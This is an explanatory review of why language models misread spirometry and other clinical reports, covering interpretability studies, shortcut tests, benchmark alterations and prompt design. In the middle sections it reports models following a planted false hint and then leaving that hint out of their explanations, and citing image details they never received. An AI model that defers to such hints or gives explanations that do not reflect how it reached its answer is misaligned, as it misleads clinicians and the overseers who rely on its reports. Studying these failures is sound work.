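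This can't explain the wrong patterns in Izmir, at least for the printed values, because both models copied all of them correctly. Correct copying doesn't show that the models used the right values when they chose a pattern. But a model that copies the ratio correctly and then doesn't use it is failing to select the right information rather than misreading it.

The curves are harder to rule out as a source of error, since the models accepted many tests that the specialists rejected after seeing the same curves. Özkan and colleagues point to programs built specifically to check spirometry quality, which have agreed closely with experts. Software can evidently do this task, even if these two models did it badly.

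Mei and colleagues coloured four curves by how much weight the curve encoder in SpiroLLM, a specialised system, gave to each part. The heaviest weights were on the falling part, where obstruction makes the line sag, both in the two people with COPD and in the two without it. The colours therefore show where the encoder gets its information, but not how it distinguishes a sagging line from a straight one.

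If A's FVC was low because A stopped exhaling too early, a model that missed this on the curve might report restriction in someone with healthy lungs.

### Failing to connect the steps

A model might be able to state every step of a rule and still fail to use the result of one step in the next. Dziri and colleagues (2023) argued in *Faith and Fate* that models often solve multi-step problems by matching parts of them to patterns seen in training, and that errors build up as problems get longer. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all four steps of a four-step rule right about 81% of the time.

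The spirometry rule is short, however, and the ratio comes near the beginning, which leaves little room for earlier errors to build up. For A, this mechanism would lead the model to state correctly that the ratio is above its limit and then diagnose obstruction anyway. Llama made a different error, leaving out the comparison altogether.

Models can connect at least some steps without writing them down. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". To trace how it reached that answer, they built a more readable approximation of part of the model from features, which are components that become active in response to something recognisable, such as a word, a place or an idea. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activated which others.

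In the graph, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activated "Austin". There was also a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the intermediate step. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort automatically generated descriptions of the features in such graphs into groups. A group for the intermediate step appeared for 97 of 100 similar prompts.

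In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, which is closer to the spirometry rule, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out (4 + 5) × 3. The features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering "9" by default, but signs of a further step caused other features to use the 9 as an intermediate result. One piece of information changed how the model used another, much as the ratio should change how a reader uses a low FVC. The architecture therefore doesn't prevent a model from following such a rule, but a model that does so in short arithmetic may not do so in a medical report.

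Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can handle much longer chains of steps. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting and with tools, solved most of the medical calculations that GLM-4.6V had failed. GPT-5.2's errors in Izmir are therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to connect steps, although the web version used there may have done less reasoning.

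Written steps help only if the answer depends on them. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a maths problem where the prompt contained a chain of reasoning, but the model's wrong answer drew very little on it. The main influences were built-in biases, especially the effect of the marker that opens every text. This is one example from mathematics, but a similar failure in spirometry would produce a report whose diagnosis doesn't match its reasoning.

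### A diagnosis inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues also provide the clearest view of a diagnosis inside a model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about.

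The model's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model. The woman's pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by her blood pressure and then the other findings. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms. Features for a rival explanation, gallbladder or bile duct disease, were also active.

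Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. This experiment is more persuasive than the graph alone because it shows that the unmentioned diagnosis affected the answer.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the example as a test of whether the model was merely repeating medical text. It argues that if the model were, links should run directly from the words in the prompt to "visual disturbances". The intermediate diagnosis is evidence against the crudest version of the idea that the model repeats text. But the model could also produce an intermediate diagnosis by associating the findings with a disease and then the disease with another symptom, without any rule that gives one finding priority over another.

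The graph doesn't show how a model would compare a value with a limit that depends on the person, which is the part of diagnosis that matters most in spirometry. A blood pressure of 162/98 is high for any adult, so the model didn't need a personal limit to recognise it. An FEV1 of 2.10 L is low for patient A but could be normal for someone older or shorter. The example also contains no normal result that should overrule several abnormal ones. The findings contributed together, with different strengths, which resembles the weighted sum more than the ordered rule. That is reasonable for preeclampsia, which doctors suspect from a combination of findings.

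Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the medical example a single, brief case study with textbook symptoms. In a harder case, about a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. They couldn't tell whether this suggestion depended on how well chest pain would distinguish between two heart conditions or on the fact that one of them can kill quickly.

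### Newer studies of medical models

Tan, Xue and colleagues found both direct associations and chains of steps in Gemma 2 2B. Given symptoms of HIV infection, the model associated fever, weight loss and thrush directly with HIV. It also followed a chain from fever to flu, then to pneumococcal infection, then to tuberculosis. This chain was medically wrong, since pneumococcus does not cause tuberculosis, but it outweighed the direct associations and the model gave the wrong answer.

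The shallow association would have been right here, and the multi-step reasoning led the model to the wrong answer. Associations are therefore not always faults, and intermediate steps do not always show understanding. Fine-tuning on medical data produced a better chain, from infections that exploit a weak immune system to immune deficiency and then HIV, and the model got the case right. But its overall accuracy on a diagnosis benchmark rose only from 50.8% to 52.3%. Tan, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions about mechanisms depend mainly on case studies, and they labelled correct and incorrect reasoning features by hand in only 10 samples.

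A larger study, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for representations of diseases in the vectors of 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used thousands of hospital discharge summaries, each labelled with the code for its main diagnosis. They grouped the codes into 17 broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory or respiratory system. For each chapter, they averaged the features that its summaries activated and subtracted the average for all the other summaries. The difference gave them a direction in the model's vectors that represented the chapter.

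Every model had such representations. At the best layer, a single feature could separate one chapter's notes from the rest with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.92, depending on the model. The features responded to more than the names of diseases. In the Qwen models, an average of only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten best features for a chapter became active when the input was just a diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction". Adding a chapter's direction to a model's vectors also affected its diagnoses, and gave the Qwen models 1.1 to 2.3 more correct answers per hundred cases.

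This is good evidence that models represent broad areas of medicine and use them to reach a diagnosis, but it doesn't show that they represent the spirometry rule. COPD, asthma and many diseases that scar the lungs all belong to the respiratory chapter, so a model could represent that chapter well and still confuse obstruction with restriction. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* is similarly coarse. It reports that Llama 3.3-70B processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers, which helps researchers decide where to look for a rule but doesn't show that the model has one.

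A feature that appeared to represent the rule "compare the ratio with its limit" might instead respond to the phrase "lower limit of normal", whether or not the model made the comparison. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma and Liang (2026) examined features that seemed to represent reasoning. Depending on the set-up, between 45% and 90% of these candidates became active when they inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning.

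### Did the guidance make Gemini overweight FVC?

After being given written guidance and examples, Gemini answered "mixed" much more often for the obstructive tests from Izmir. Özkan and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have led it to give more weight to a low FVC, or to combined features, relative to the ratio. They offer this only as a hypothesis because nobody outside Google can inspect how Gemini reached its answers.

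The published results support only part of this explanation. If Gemini had given more weight to FVC and less to the ratio, it should have recognised obstruction less often and answered "restrictive" more often in these tests, but it did neither. It seems to have kept its reading of the ratio and added a finding about FVC.

The results for the tests that the specialists called normal support the same conclusion. The published totals imply that Gemini labelled at least 12 of these 183 tests "restrictive" before the guidance and only 6 afterwards. If Gemini had simply given a low FVC more weight, these false alarms should have increased. Gemini may instead have started to compare FVC with its LLN rather than a looser cutoff, and then followed the written definition that a low ratio and a low FVC together make a mixed pattern. This would explain both changes better. If so, some of its disagreements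 with the specialists came from following the rule more literally.

GPT-5.2 received the same material and gave fewer "mixed" answers in the obstructive tests, so the wording of the guidance can't be the whole explanation.

Even if Özkan and colleagues are right, extra weight on FVC wouldn't reproduce Llama's error. It would lead a model to call patient A's pattern restrictive, which is correct for a normal ratio with a low FVC. But the model might overlook obstruction in people whose ratio and FVC are both low.

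| Mechanism | Predicted answer for patient A | Where errors should be most common |
|---|---|---|
| Associations in the text | COPD, especially if A smokes | Low volumes with a normal ratio |
| Competing rules | Obstruction if the model applies the 80% cutoff to FEV1, otherwise no obstruction | Ratios between 0.70 and the LLN |
| Weak comparison of decimals | No obstruction, unless the ratio and its limit are in different formats | Reports with mixed formats |
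| Heuristic arithmetic | No obstruction | Ratios near the limit, or reports without an LLN |
| Misread images or curves | Depends on the wrong digit, or false restriction if A stopped blowing early | Tests of poor quality |
| Failure to connect steps | A correct statement about the ratio, followed by a diagnosis of obstruction | Rules with many steps |
| Extra weight on a low FVC | Restrictive pattern, which is correct | A low ratio with a low FVC |

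## Is it shallow association, or something else?

When a model calls patient A obstructed, the answer doesn't show whether the model relied on an association, applied the 80% cutoff to FEV1 or misjudged a decimal. Mei and colleagues reasonably guessed from one report that shallow association caused Llama's misreading. Researchers can learn more by changing part of the input and checking whether the answer changes.

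Whether the model's answer should change depends on which detail researchers change. If A's FVC were 3.60 L instead of 2.60 L, the ratio would fall from 0.81 to 0.58, and the answer should change because the ratio decides whether A has obstruction. If the report only added that A smokes, the answer should stay the same. Researchers can also remove the familiar answer and offer "COPD", "asthma" and "neither" as choices. A model that had applied the rule to A could choose "neither", while one that had only learned to link a low FEV1 with these diseases would probably pick one of them.

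### Removing the familiar answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried this with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They took 100 questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked the altered questions, 68 remained in which the new option was correct. Six models then answered both versions of these questions, writing out their reasoning.

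All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The other three lost more than o3-mini but less than Llama. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the questions should have done equally well on both versions, because the medicine had not changed.

That argument is a little too strong, because the altered questions are also harder. A model has to reject every other option to choose "none", whereas in the original it only has to recognise a good one. The clinician who checked the 100 questions removed 32 of them, presumably because one of the remaining options was still defensible. No doctors took the test, so we don't know how far their scores would have fallen.

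MedQA is also public, and a model that had memorised its answers would score lower when those answers were removed. Memorising an exam is a different shortcut from linking a low FEV1 with COPD, and this experiment can't distinguish between them. It does show that some models' scores depended heavily on seeing the expected answer, and that the scores of the two models built for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, depended on it least.

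### Changes that shouldn't matter

*The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft study by Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), reports a wider set of tests on questions that combine a short case description with a medical image. In the first test, which removed the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*.

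The text of a question may contain enough information to answer it, so a high score without the image doesn't necessarily mean the model used a shortcut. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed required the image. They also altered the answer options in several ways but always kept the correct one. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy; guessing would give 20%.

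| Change to the options | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Options in a new order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option replaced with "Unknown" | 42.9% | 71.7% |
| One wrong option replaced with an unrelated one | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| All four wrong options replaced with unrelated ones | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the image, GPT-5 did much better than guessing until all the wrong options were unrelated to the question. If it had memorised each correct answer, it should still have picked that answer from among unrelated options. It seems to have relied on the set of options as a whole, either because it had memorised the set or because some diagnoses are more common answers than others. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer without the image, which was the more sensible response.

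The results in the right-hand column are more reassuring. With the image present, reordering the options didn't lower GPT-5's score, and its gain of eight questions could be due to chance. GPT-5 used clues from the options when it lacked the decisive evidence, but that doesn't show it would prefer those clues when it had the evidence. Llama, by contrast, had both the ratio and its LLN but used neither.

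More recent results also suggest that the order of the options is now a minor problem. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. They showed each model three worked examples in which the answer was always B, then asked a question with a different answer. The models wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time.

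A direct hint had a much larger effect. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct, GPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. These models learn to take account of what users say, so some deference is unsurprising, but it could be dangerous in a clinic. A spirometry request form might include "known COPD", and a model that deferred to it would misread A even if it could interpret the ratio correctly. Özkan and colleagues were therefore wise to delete the software's interpretation before showing the Izmir reports to the models.

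### Changing the decisive evidence

For an ordered rule, the most important test is whether a model changes its answer when the decisive value changes. Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on 40 questions. They replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct, and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%.

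They think the models relied on learned links between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. The accuracy figures don't show whether the models kept their old answers or chose different wrong ones. GPT-5 got about half of the altered questions right, so the new image must often have influenced its answers.

In a larger experiment, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted how often models stuck with a familiar solution after the problem had changed, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Kim and colleagues had reported this effect in language models in 2025, using mARC-QA, a test of inflexible clinical reasoning. Chen and colleagues built 5,383 pairs of nearly identical cases covering 49 diseases. In one case of each pair, a language model replaced the findings that separate the disease from its closest rival, so that the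 rival became the correct diagnosis.

The table shows how each model did on the altered case when it had diagnosed the original correctly. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Original case correct | Then chose the new diagnosis | Then kept the old diagnosis | Then chose another disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
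| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29% | 43% | 28% |

All three models kept the old diagnosis more often than they switched to the right one. In over 35% of its errors, GPT-5 completely ignored the decisive findings, which resembles Llama's failure to compare the ratio with its limit. In others, GPT-5 mentioned the findings but analysed them too little or explained them away.

Chen and colleagues also claim that stronger models are more prone to this error because they have learned the usual patterns too well. Their results give little support for this. GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis more often than Claude did, but the two models switched to the correct diagnosis equally often, and Claude's remaining answers were more varied.

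The cases have weaknesses too. Two of the three models that checked whether the altered findings pointed to the new disease, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% valid, but they judged whether the intended diagnoses were appropriate, which is easier than making a diagnosis. Since most of the text still describes the original disease, some doctors might also have kept the old diagnosis. The results compare models only with one another, so they can't show whether doctors would do better.

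Even with these reservations, the MedEinst results are the best evidence here that large models give a familiar overall picture more weight than a decisive finding. They don't show that the same thing happens in spirometry, where the decisive finding is a number printed beside its limit. Comparing two numbers may be easier than noticing an unusual symptom in a case description.

### Can a model explain how it decided?

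Reading the model's explanation would be simpler, but even a medically sound explanation may not be faithful. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an unfaithful explanation when it described carrying the 1 in a sum that it had done another way.

Gu and colleagues read models' explanations by hand and found medical examples of this. Some models answered correctly and supported the answer with details of an image they had never received. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of every model they tried except o4-mini.

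In the hint experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, although it had changed most of their answers. Claude mentioned it in 51% of the cases where the hint was wrong, but followed it about as often as the others.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can leave something out without being false. Any short explanation omits most of what happened inside the model. In their experiments on general reasoning tasks, models mentioned the hint far more often when they had room to write more, up to 90% of the time in some settings. A hint could also act through the written reasoning without appearing in it. However, lack of space probably doesn't fully explain the omissions in the medical experiment, because Afolabi and colleagues limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens and Claude still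 mentioned the hint most often.

Another way to test an explanation is to remove the evidence it cites. Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question, then blacked out the quotations one at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The researchers take this as a sign that models often write their reasons to fit an answer they have already reached.

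Removing a step slightly lowered accuracy for all three models, so the removals did more harm than good overall. They also say that removing a step improved the answer more often than it harmed it, which is misleading. That claim compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and there were few wrong answers to begin with (only eight for GPT-5).

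*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) describes a similar experiment on 150 MedQA questions with six mostly smaller models. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. The answer changed 23.3% of the time overall, 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suggest that many correct answers come from shortcuts, with the reasons added afterwards.

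The first problem with this conclusion is that medical evidence often overlaps. A doctor might diagnose appendicitis from pain, fever and a swollen appendix on a scan, and would keep the diagnosis if the fever were removed from the notes, even though the fever was part of the evidence. Easy questions probably contain more overlapping clues than hard ones, which could explain why correct answers changed less.

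The other problem is that answers can change by chance. When Bolla and colleagues repeated unaltered questions, GPT-4o-mini gave its most common answer 92% of the time, so two runs of the same question could disagree up to about 15% of the time (1 − 0.92²). For MiniMax-M2.5 that upper limit is about 17%, which is higher than the 13% of removals that changed its answer. Unless the removal runs used settings that allowed less variation, some of the changes had nothing to do with the missing concept.

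In their worked example, GPT-4o-mini cited DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid hormone as reasons for its answer about a newborn, and the answer changed when the researchers removed either one. But the case, as printed, mentions neither. If the full question didn't mention them either, removing them left the question unchanged, and the answers changed by chance.

Bolla and colleagues found that the more consistently a model answers a question, the less its cited reasons seem to matter, which they call the "self-consistency trap". Chance would also explain this finding, because an answer that changes easily between runs will change more often when someone edits the question.

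These experiments therefore give only weak evidence that models' medical explanations are false, but no reason to trust them either. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, a 2026 review, identifies faithfulness as the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. The review found no clinical study that had compared a model's written reasons with what was happening inside it.

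Spirometry would be a better subject for removal experiments because the rule leaves less room for overlapping evidence. But blacking out the printed ratio wouldn't be enough, since a model can recalculate it by dividing FEV1 by FVC.

### Do good reasons rule out pattern matching?

One large study reaches the opposite conclusion to Mei and colleagues. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the records of 300 patients from a public hospital in Johannesburg, including scans and blood tests. Pairs of specialists supplied the reference diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. A jury of three language models then scored the ten models' diagnoses and reasoning from 1 to 5.

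The two scores were strongly correlated (Spearman correlation 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings), and across 3,033 answers they never differed by 3 or more points. Bassett and colleagues conclude that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis", although they say that a full answer to the question is beyond the scope of their work.

The correlation doesn't justify that conclusion. The reasoning score measured how closely a model's account matched the specialists' account. A model that reached the right diagnosis by association could then list the usual evidence for it, which would resemble what the specialists wrote. A model with the wrong diagnosis would cite evidence for the wrong disease and score badly on both diagnosis and reasoning. Llama's misreading would fit this pattern, because its incorrect reasons supported its incorrect diagnosis.

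If the models wrote their reasons after the diagnosis, those reasons can't have produced it, because a language model writes from beginning to end. Bassett and colleagues say they asked for the reasoning "to justify" the diagnoses, which suggests that it came afterwards, but they don't publish the prompt or give the order. Even knowing the order might not show whether the reasoning produced the diagnosis, because most of these models can work through a problem in hidden text before they write the visible answer.

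The scoring could also have strengthened the correlation. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper on the jury, reports that each juror saw the diagnosis and the reasoning together and scored both. A juror who had just marked a diagnosis as wrong may well have been harsher on the argument for it. Each juror's scores for diagnosis, reasoning and safety correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.88. Human panels showed the same tendency, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, so the fault isn't peculiar to machines.

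The jurors didn't see the patients' records, so they couldn't check whether a finding a model cited was real. Rouillard and colleagues say the jurors received the specialists' reasoning, but Bassett and colleagues say they didn't. All three jurors were among the ten models tested, but Rouillard and colleagues looked for favouritism towards models from a juror's own company and found almost none.

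The absence of 3-point gaps is weaker evidence than it seems, because such a gap would require one score near the top of the scale and the other near the bottom. The final scores were averages over three jurors, who rarely gave a 5, and the models' average scores were close to 3.

The correlation is still evidence against a cruder failure, in which models give the same generic reasons for every diagnosis. Bassett and colleagues accidentally produced better evidence that models use the patient's data. They first supplied the radiology reports as images of 128 by 128 pixels, too small to read, though the models also had the scans themselves. When seven of the models received readable reports, six improved and Claude Opus 4.1 did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, going from 2.90 to 3.28 on a combined score out of 5. The comparison tests whether information affects a model's answer, but it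 can't show whether the model would let one decisive finding overrule the rest.

### Why can models beat doctors and still fail a simple rule?

The ten models did well in other respects. All of them scored higher on average than the diagnoses made by the hospital's ward doctors. More senior specialists made new diagnoses for 20 patients on whom the models and the original specialists disagreed most. Measured against these new diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.29 and the original specialists 2.57. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because the senior specialists could see the models' diagnoses and because strong disagreement is more likely where the original specialists had made a mistake.

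Other studies support the same conclusion. In April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues reported in *Science* that OpenAI's o1 identified the correct diagnosis at triage in 67% of cases in a study of 76 emergency patients in the United States, compared with 55% and 50% for two experienced doctors (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*). In October, Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that simulates a panel of experts and works through a case step by step, was more than twice as accurate as generalist doctors on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*).

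Weaker models alone can't explain the failures in spirometry. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro was among the three best models in Johannesburg, but in Izmir, Gemini 3 Pro recognised only about three-fifths of the obstructive tests.

One likely reason is that the two tasks require different skills. A hard case usually contains many findings that point to the same disease, so a model that combines them can overlook one and still be right. The model also benefits from knowing about far more rare diseases than a generalist doctor can remember. Spirometry requires very little knowledge, but the model has to follow one number even when several others suggest a different answer. The weighted sum that gives the wrong answer for patient A could do well on a case with 20 findings.

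The choice of patients also matters, because collections of difficult cases consist mainly of people who have a disease. A model that diagnoses too readily will lose few points on them, but Llama's main error was diagnosing COPD in people who didn't have it.

Scoring can also hide a lack of precision. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, told the Science Media Centre that the task in Brodeur and colleagues' emergency study was to list possible diagnoses as a second opinion, not to manage patients. The blogger allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that some of the study's scoring rewarded long answers, because a model could add unnecessary tests and specialist referrals without losing marks. On diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, where the scoring was more focused, the model had no significant advantage over doctors.

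That criticism is plausible, but it doesn't fit every result. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Rao and colleagues found models were accurate at naming a final diagnosis and worse at listing the possibilities beforehand. If long lists were the main source of the models' success, we would expect the opposite.

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) offers a broader explanation. Models repeatedly failed at four kinds of structured clinical inference even when they had the relevant knowledge, which the paper attributes to "shallow heuristics tied to surface form". It also argues that larger models won't fix this, because the architecture lacks the representations that such reasoning requires. The failures are good evidence that knowledge isn't enough, but the claim about architecture is too strong, since Claude 3.5 Haiku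 used "Texas" as an intermediate step towards "Austin".

### A spirometry test that could tell

In most hospital reports, a low ratio and a low FEV1 occur together, so a model can correctly identify obstruction from the FEV1 when it should be using the ratio. Researchers could separate the two by editing real reports to cover every combination of low and normal values, then asking the model only whether each test shows obstruction.

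The first four reports can describe patient A, combining an FEV1 of either 2.10 L (low) or 2.95 L (slightly above predicted) with a ratio of either 0.81 or 0.65. The other four describe patients B and C, whose ratios fall between the LLN and 0.70, each with a low and a normal FEV1. The right-hand columns show the answers a model would give if it followed the LLN, if it followed the fixed ratio, and if it based its answer only on whether FEV1 was low.

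| Patient | Ratio (LLN) | FEV1 | Follows the LLN | Follows 0.70 | Tracks FEV1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 (0.69) | low | no | no | yes |
| A | 0.81 (0.69) | normal | no | no | no |
| A | 0.65 (0.69) | low | yes | yes | yes |
| A | 0.65 (0.69) | normal | yes | yes | no |
| B | 0.68 (0.65) | low | no | yes | yes |
| B | 0.68 (0.65) | normal | no | yes | no |
| C | 0.72 (0.75) | low | yes | no | yes |
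| C | 0.72 (0.75) | normal | yes | no | no |

Any two of these strategies disagree on four of the eight reports, so if a model followed one consistently, it would be easy to tell which. A model that always answered "yes" would match each strategy on only half of the reports. The reference answers come from arithmetic, so the experiment wouldn't depend on specialists, whose readings in Izmir may not have followed the written rule.

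The design resembles MedEinst's pairs, except that the decisive finding is indisputable. The studies in Izmir and Jeddah used unaltered hospital reports. Mei and colleagues removed numbers from SpiroLLM's input, which shows whether the model can work without them but not which number it uses when numbers conflict.

In each edited report, FVC must equal FEV1 divided by the ratio, or a model that checks the division will find a contradiction. FVC therefore can't stay fixed. In the report with a ratio of 0.65 and a normal FEV1, A's FVC would be 4.54 L, which is unusually large but possible. Asking only about obstruction avoids most of the difficulty, since FVC affects the name of the pattern but not the answer to that question.

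Researchers would also need to run each report several times, because otherwise they could easily mistake the kind of variation that GPT-5.5 showed in Jeddah for an effect of FEV1. The useful measure is the difference between how often a model reports obstruction when FEV1 is low and how often it does so when FEV1 is normal and the ratio is the same. For a model that follows either threshold, this difference should be close to zero. With 100 different people in each row of the table, the share of "yes" answers would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

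The prompt matters for B and C. If it doesn't name a threshold, a model can reasonably use either the LLN or 0.70. If it specifies the LLN and gives its value, a model that still uses 0.70 is failing to follow instructions. Running both versions would separate a preference for one guideline from an inability to apply the other. A third version that specifies the LLN but omits its value would show whether the model can work it out.

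Finding that a model tracks FEV1 would still leave open why it does so, but a few more reports could narrow this down. Suppose A's ratio stays at 0.81 while FEV1 rises in steps:

- **2.10 L** is below the LLN of 2.20 L and is 74% of predicted.
- **2.25 L** is above the LLN but only 79% of predicted.
- **2.60 L** is 92% of predicted.
- **2.95 L** is 104% of predicted.

A model that wrongly used the LLN for FEV1 to judge obstruction would stop reporting obstruction at an FEV1 of 2.25 L. One that used the 80% cutoff would stop at 2.60 L, and one that treated every value below predicted as abnormal, as Llama apparently did, would stop at 2.95 L.

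A shallow association would probably make "obstruction" gradually less likely as FEV1 rose, while a misplaced cutoff should cause a sudden change at one value. An association should also be sensitive to details the rule doesn't use. If adding "smoker" to a report with the same numbers made a model answer "obstruction" more often, that would be much more direct evidence of shallow association than Llama's single misreading.

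## What makes a model follow the rule?

Developers can try to prevent these errors without knowing what causes them. They can explain the rule in the prompt, train the model on worked examples, or leave the decision to a rule engine, an ordinary program that applies written criteria exactly.

### Explaining the rule in the prompt

In Izmir, written guidance and 200 examples barely changed how often GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the specialists. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts of such a prompt one at a time and compared the results with those of a rule engine. The task was to plan lung cancer treatment from 1,000 real patient records.

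Guidelines sort these patients into nine scenarios, each with its own treatments, based on a series of questions in a fixed order. The first question is whether the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. If it has, the next is whether the tumour has a "driver" mutation, which certain drugs can target. If it doesn't, the next is whether the patient has only a few metastases. Someone with a driver mutation and three metastases therefore belongs in a driver scenario, even though they also fit the description of having few metastases. As in spirometry, the answer to an early question determines whether a later finding matters.

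The model and the rule engine received the same facts about each patient, including the correct stage of the cancer, and had to choose the scenario. Lu and colleagues built up the model's prompt in steps:

| Who chose the scenario | Right scenario | Right broad group | Right scenario, cancer not spread | Right scenario, cancer spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
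| + the guideline's entry rules | 59.5% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 94.2% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| + nine worked examples | 35.4% | 93.3% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| + a vote over five answers | 36.1% | 93.3% | 58.2% | 12.5% |
| Only valid answers allowed, no written reasoning | 12.0% | 51.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Rule engine | 79.9% | 94.2% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

Adding the entry rules helped the model a lot with patients whose cancer had spread. For other patients, the model did as well without the rules, scoring only about 4 points below the rule engine.

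Lu and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning doesn't reliably help. That is true for choosing the exact scenario, where the model got no better, but step-by-step reasoning raised the share of choices in the right broad group from 75.2% to 94.2%, which equals the rule engine's score.

The last two changes to the prompt are less informative. A vote over five answers can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. When the model could give only valid answers, it scored 12.0%, about the score expected from guessing at random among nine scenarios. A drop that large may reflect a problem with the set-up rather than a limit of the model.

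### Who decided which scenario was right?

The reference came from the treatment plans that the patients' own doctors had written. A simple program searched each plan for the diagnosis and certain treatment keywords, and inferred from them which scenario the doctor had in mind. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that no independent clinicians checked the result.

The rule engine followed its rules every time, so its 79.9% doesn't measure how often it did so. In the other cases, the doctor may have departed from the guideline, the keyword program may have misread the plan, or the facts given to the rule engine may have been wrong. Lu and colleagues could have measured how well the model followed the rules by comparing the model's choices directly with the rule engine's, but they don't report this.

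The labels on the nine worked examples came from the rule engine rather than from doctors. This kept the test answers out of the prompt, but a model that learned perfectly from the examples would copy the rule engine and score 79.9%. It could not learn from them where doctors tend to depart from the guideline. The experiment can therefore show that a model falls short of the rule engine, but not whether better examples could teach it to choose as doctors do.

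The examples should have agreed with the entry rules in the same prompt, so the source of the labels doesn't explain why the examples did so much harm. Lu and colleagues added the examples on top of the step-by-step reasoning, so we also don't know whether the examples would have done harm without it.

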